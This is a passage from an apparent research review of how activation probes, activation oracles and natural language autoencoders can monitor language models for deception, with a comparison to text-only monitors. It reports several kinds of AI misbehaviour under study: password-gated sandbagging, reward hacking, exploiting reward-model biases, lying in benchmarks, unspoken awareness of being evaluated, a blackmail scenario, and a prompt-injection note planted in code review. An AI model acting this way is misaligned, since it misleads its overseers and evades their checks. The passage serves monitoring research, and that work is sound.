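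A model that says something false in a test may be role-playing. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a short piece of fiction that described its own rigid posture and "mask of professional calm". When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Like an actor saying false things on stage, the model may have no intention to deceive, and so its internal states may contain no such intention for a probe to detect.

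Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said that it was Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. By contrast, it almost always stopped playing the characters in MASK when told that it could. Labelling every claim to be Qwen as a lie assumes that Gemini still believed it was Gemini.

Liars' Bench (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers both prompted and trained lying, and found that existing detectors did little better than chance in many settings. In one setting, the prompt says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon, and the benchmark counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered correctly without that warning. When Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter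 and then told the user it had done so to disrupt the plan, which makes little sense as an attempt to deceive.

Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer keys for this setting in Llama's transcripts. It flagged 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If every flagged label were wrong, a perfect detector would match 66% of the "lying" labels and 87% of the "honest" ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. Label errors on this scale would make a good detector look mediocre, but they can't fully explain the near-chance results.

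A few observations suggest that a model's state sometimes lacks the distinction a probe is meant to detect. One set of models underperforms on tests unless the prompt contains a password. Cooney and colleagues quote the creators of these models as saying that they "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, their states would contain no representation of deliberate underperformance. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, a model used in many earlier studies of deception, also falsely confessed to hidden habits on 17.5% to 20% of questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If Llama's picture of its own behaviour is unreliable, a follow-up question may not produce an informative state. This evidence is only indirect, because a model can represent something that it reports badly.

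Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem and find that each helps only partly. Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, which are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what the model knows. They could label examples using the model's written reasoning, but a probe trained on those labels might detect text about deceiving people, and examples in which the model deceived someone without writing about it would be labelled honest. They could also train a model to hold a particular belief, but they would still have to check that it does.

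Cooney and colleagues add that this check is itself a form of lie detection. Experimenters can include only lies whose underlying belief they have detected in some other way, so their tests may leave out the lies that are hardest to catch. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, since an agent's actions can contradict what it says. An agent that deletes a file and then denies it gives an experimenter more evidence than a chatbot that makes two incompatible statements.

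### Monitors after a model update

Even a well-tested probe can fail when the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect four targets: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse. He then updated the models in 12 ways and ran the original probes on the updated models' activations. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons, which are far from independent because they involve only two models.

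Quantization lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43–54%, and in about 14% it ended below 0.70. Fine-tuning a model that already had 4-bit weights reduced probe performance the most, although 4-bit quantization alone had very little effect. The small effect of quantization fits the earlier account of it as a small change to the model. Fine-tuning deliberately changes the weights, which also changes the model's internal states.

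Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for probes that detect prompts calling for a refusal. Small changes in AUROC could come with larger losses at the thresholds an operator would use. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median fall in AUROC across all updates was 0.014, but recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of about 12 percentage points.

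Probes that Duan retrained on the updated states recovered most of the lost performance, so the states still contained the distinction, but in a different direction from the one the old probe read. Of 216 selected cases, 111 needed repair, and Duan repaired them all without new labels by realigning the new states with the old ones. Without this method, an operator who has to replace a probe after every update would need new examples of rare and dangerous behaviour each time.

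### Moving a monitor to a different model

Two separately trained models have no reason to use the same directions, and their states may not even have the same length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, published in October, avoid this problem by describing each state through its angles to the states of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For a state u and an anchor's state v, the angle is

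*s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))*

Suppose one model places two anchors at 0° and 90° and a new prompt at 30°. The prompt's description is its angles to the anchors, (30°, 60°). If a second model has the same arrangement rotated by 45°, the anchors are at 45° and 135° and the prompt is at 75°, but the description is still (30°, 60°). A probe trained on such descriptions in one model can therefore run on another without change. The method works only if both models arrange the prompts similarly, which the injectivity theorem does not guarantee.

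Bakker and Louizos joined the states from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't need to find matching layers. They used 300 or 600 anchors, which reduced tens of thousands of numbers to a few hundred angles. This discards a lot of information, but a probe on the angles did almost as well as an ordinary probe when tested on the model it was trained on. For unsafe exchanges in BeaverTails, a collection of prompts for safety research, its AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.965 for the ordinary probe.

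Researchers trained a probe on each of several models, chose the one that transferred best among them, and applied it to a held-out model. On BeaverTails, its AUROC was 0.864, or 0.364 above chance. A probe trained on the held-out model itself scored 0.449 above chance, so the transferred probe kept 81% of that margin. On real conversations from Toxic-chat, it kept 90%. The average across these two datasets was 85%, and it was higher for trivia and mathematics. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose states have the same length, performed at chance.

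The losses were larger at low false-alarm rates and for less similar models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the probes for unsafe exchanges scored only 0.575 on BeaverTails and 0.669 on Toxic-chat. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because newer models rarely gave unsafe answers. An imported probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524 on the same model. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785, so the model's states contained information that the imported probe missed.

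None of these experiments involved deception. Llama Guard, a text classifier, supplied the labels for unsafe exchanges, so the labels depended only on what the user and the model had written. A deception probe would also need the new model to represent its own lies in much the same way as the old one, and researchers would need reliable examples of those lies to check this.

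## Whether activations tell a monitor more than the text does

A model computes its hidden states from its weights and the transcript, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. Anyone who has both can repeat the calculation. Let X be the transcript, W the weights, Z the full set of states and Y any label that the transcript and weights determine, such as "this answer is a lie". In exact arithmetic,

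*I(Z; Y | X, W) = 0*

so the states add nothing for someone who already has the transcript and the weights. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the transcript records which tokens the model picked.

A text monitor normally has only the transcript. Suppose two models both answer "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. One has learned that the capital is Canberra and is hiding it, while the other has learned the wrong city. If an auditor can't tell which model answered and both are equally likely, the transcript leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the answer is a lie. The hidden states could remove that uncertainty because they depend on the weights, which differ between the two models. The weights could too, but nobody knows how to read a belief directly from billions of parameters.

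The advantage of activations is therefore that they provide more usable information, in the sense of Xu and colleagues, because the model has already interpreted the text and a simple monitor can use the result. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion to process the same token. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, and reports that they work efficiently in real time.

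### When a replay differs from the original run

Recomputing the states requires the complete transcript. A log that omits the system prompt or hidden reasoning will produce different states. The argument also fails if someone adds a steering vector while the model is running, because the transcript contains no record of it.

Replaying even a complete transcript may produce slightly different activations, because rounding depends on the hardware, the software and how many prompts the computer processes together. These differences matter most when two outputs are almost equally likely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt that showed a reward for even ones. Whether the answer was odd or even depended on small details of the prompt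 and on the numerical details of the calculation. The result didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

### Predicting whether a hint changed the answer

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a monitor needs the states from the run that produced a behaviour or whether states from a similar run are enough.

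Researchers gave models forum posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each prompt contained a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think". The model answered A or B without any written reasoning. The researchers also ran each prompt without the hint, and kept only the cases where the model's answer in the run with the hint agreed with the hint. A case was positive if the model gave the other answer without the hint. The monitor had to predict which cases were positive using only the run with the hint.

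Each monitor was a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights attached to the model. It stayed off while the model processed the transcript, then switched on for the follow-up question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" This let it use the model's stored calculations from every layer and position without altering them, which avoids the problems of choosing a layer and pooling scores. To check that such monitors use internal states, the researchers either added a random vector to one state in Qwen3-14B or subtracted it. The monitors learned to report which had been done, although the text contained no clue.

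The main experiment compared monitors given four versions of the transcript:

- the original
- a paraphrase, in which another model reworded the post
- a reformatted version, with the same words packed into a single user message and tags marking who wrote what
- the original words and format after an added system prompt, which explained that this was a replay

The researchers trained and tested a separate monitor on each version, but the labels always came from the original run. The table gives the monitors' AUROCs, averaged over five training runs, and the results of two simpler methods. One is to ask the model the follow-up question without any training. The other is to use the answer margin, which is how much more probable the hinted answer was than the alternative. A narrow margin suggests the model would have answered differently without the hint.

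| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, reformatted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

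The original run gave the best result for every model, but its lead over the best altered version was only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, which had the smallest lead, the 95% confidence interval included zero.

All of these monitors used the target model's own weights and states, and only the transcript that produced the states varied. The experiment therefore shows that states from a slightly different run are almost as useful as the originals. It doesn't show that a text classifier would do as well, because it included no monitor trained on a different model.

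The "original" states also came from a replay. The researchers recorded the tokens of each run, passed them through the model again with the same software versions, number format and batch size, and trained the monitor on the resulting states. Monitors trained on live states from Qwen3-14B performed nearly identically. The small advantage of the original run therefore came from having the exact transcript, and a monitor could get the same benefit by recomputing the states later.

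### When paraphrasing changes the behaviour

The paraphrase was the least useful version, scoring 0.07 to 0.10 lower than the original. This may be partly because rewording a post sometimes changes what the model would have said without the hint. In the 13–17% of test examples where this happened, the monitor had to predict a label that was wrong for the text it was given.

Oldfield and colleagues then analyzed these examples separately, using the original wording for every method. All the methods did worse on them than on the other examples, and the AUROC of the answer margin was up to 0.275 lower. The monitor with the original run had the highest average in all four models, often by more than in the full test. The model was probably close to undecided in these examples, so even adding a system prompt might have changed what it would have done. The researchers don't claim to know why the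 original run helps.

The second task tested prompt injection. A model reviewed proposed code changes, and the data it retrieved contained a planted note with an instruction to accept the change and a claim that a human had already approved it. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. The two larger models each gave the same answer almost every time, so only Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 12B gave a usable mix of answers. The monitor with the original run scored 0.94 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, about 0.01 above the best altered version on each model. The answer margin scored 0.56 on Qwen, close to chance, and 0.82 on Gemma, slightly above the trained monitor.

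The original run also helped monitors predict whether adding a hint would change Qwen3-14B's answer, even though that run didn't include the hint. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on monitoring the model as it processes the hint.

In all of these tasks, an operator could get the correct label by editing the prompt and running the model again. This makes the tasks easy to score but also means nobody needs a monitor for them. Deception is harder to check because there may be no simple edit that reveals it.

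### Describing activations in words

A probe detects only the property its developer trained it to detect. In *LatentQA* (2026), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training examples need known answers, so they come from conversations in which an earlier instruction fixes some property of the reply. For example, if the instruction is to give a paradox about quantum mechanics, the decoder can learn to answer questions about the topic from the activations alone. Adam Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders activation oracles. They found that the decoders answer questions better after learning to reconstruct the text surrounding an activation.

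The question put to an activation oracle can itself suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and found that rewording a question raised or lowered their scores by about 10%. When they asked one why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up explanation about users wanting a memorable name. The researchers note that their simple training method probably made these problems worse.

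A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text without being given a question about them. It uses two networks, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a short description. The reconstructor uses only that description to predict the original activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that this test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly.

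They measure the quality of the reconstructions as the share of variance explained:

*1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to the mean activation)*

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always producing the mean activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Suppose that in the toy model from the start, with its states of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.2, the verbalizer writes only "cake", "bike" or "bomb", and the reconstructor produces 3.1 for both bomb prompts. The score is about 0.994, even though the description doesn't distinguish between the two bomb prompts, which is the one distinction a safety monitor needs.

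### What a short description leaves out

The autoencoders in the study explained 60–80% of the variance, so 20–40% was missing from their reconstructions. The reward depends most on the details that most affect the squared distance, so the description may omit a detail that matters for safety but barely changes the activation.

Length also limits what a description can contain, since each one is under 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,500 bits. If readable English carries about 3 bits per token, the practical limit is closer to 1,500 bits. By comparison, a Llama-3-8B state stored at 16 bits per number takes up 65,536 bits. The verbalizer also can't copy the whole prompt, because training includes activations from contexts of more than 500 tokens.

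Some of the limited space in the verbalizer's descriptions goes to false statements. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, included a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Such an error might still help the reconstructor, since the source is on the right topic. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

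Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. They also checked whether the two networks had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

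### What these descriptions have revealed

The autoencoders helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", its most obvious link to Russian, and long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response.

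They also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested but didn't say so. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those sets the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

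The model's real beliefs are unknown, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect them. The number of flags rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic. This supports using the flags to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often the model suspects a test. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 tokens often did not include the short passage where the model voiced it.

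The team also built an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. In an earlier study, Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained this version to exploit the supposed biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The biases came from a fictional study in the model's training data. The agent could discover this without seeing the training data when it had an autoencoder and could talk to the model.

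However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. An activation might have triggered that knowledge without containing it in full. The autoencoder also gave no benefit when the agent could search just the early training data, because that text included the fictional study and searching it was enough.

### Comparisons with readers of the text alone

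These successes don't establish that activations tell a monitor more than the transcript does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests of whether the descriptions recover known facts, such as traits of the user, but they acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five. They also acknowledge that asking the model whether it thinks a transcript comes from an evaluation might detect that it suspects this. They prefer descriptions because a follow-up question lets the model reason further about the transcript, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

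Oldfield and colleagues cite work by Millicent Li and others, who found that on tests of factual recall, text-only baselines can match methods that put activations into words. They also cite an experiment by Tomer Ashuach and colleagues on probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The probes kept much of their accuracy when the model had read only a description of the nouns and entities in the question, so such a probe may be detecting a difficult topic rather than a mistake by the model.

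*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script with the function randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names were causing the error.

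An AI investigator ran thousands of such experiments, and the researchers turned the results into true and false claims about whether a particular edit would change a behaviour. An edit had to change the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points to count as a true claim and by no more than 15 to count as a false one. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions of the test, it could also consult one of three tools:

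- an activation oracle
- a natural language autoencoder
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned set and gives a short description of each

None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 optimized the prompts and settings overnight. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on natural language autoencoders, so unfamiliarity with that tool is unlikely to explain its failure.

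The tools influenced the predictions, but helpful evidence in some cases was offset by missing or misleading evidence in others. Their output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but rarely explained how the two were connected. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6%.

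The states may not contain that connection in a usable form. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing how the model would process a different prompt, which depends on its weights and the states from the original run. Karvonen and colleagues also consider two less fundamental explanations. The states may contain the connection but the tools fail to show it, or the predictor may need better instructions for using the tools.

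They also tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model's predictions about the other were as good as the other's predictions about itself. But Belinda Li and colleagues had earlier found that some models explain their own activations better than other models can, so the question remains open.

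Opus is far more capable than the models it was predicting, so it may have inferred most of what mattered from the text. Activations might help more when a developer is monitoring the most capable model available, since no stronger model could read the text, but the experiment didn't test that case.

### Why audits and everyday behaviour give different results

Activations have been most useful for investigating models with deliberately hidden habits. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model trained to keep a word secret. An investigator can search the concepts active just before the model starts to reply for any that don't appear in the conversation. This works because the secret comes from the weights, so a reader of the transcript can't see it. In the randomNum example, by contrast, the cause was already visible in the prompt.

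A model that learned to deceive in training might resemble the model with the secret word, which would favour activation monitors. But researchers usually create hidden habits through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually obvious traces in the activations. Habits that develop during ordinary training might be harder to spot. Karvonen and colleagues also examined four explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with the autoencoder, including the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. Opus could guess each explanation from just a description of the behaviour.

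### Cost and the case for internal monitoring

Natural language autoencoders use up much of the compute that reading activations would otherwise save. They generate about 500 tokens per activation, so describing one activation at each position of a 1,000-token conversation would take about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe that takes little compute could scan the whole transcript and select a few positions for the autoencoder to describe, but the autoencoder would never receive any evidence the probe missed.

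Lindsey (December 2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team is giving more attention to internal monitoring, partly because models may write down less of their thinking, which would leave less for a text monitor to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.
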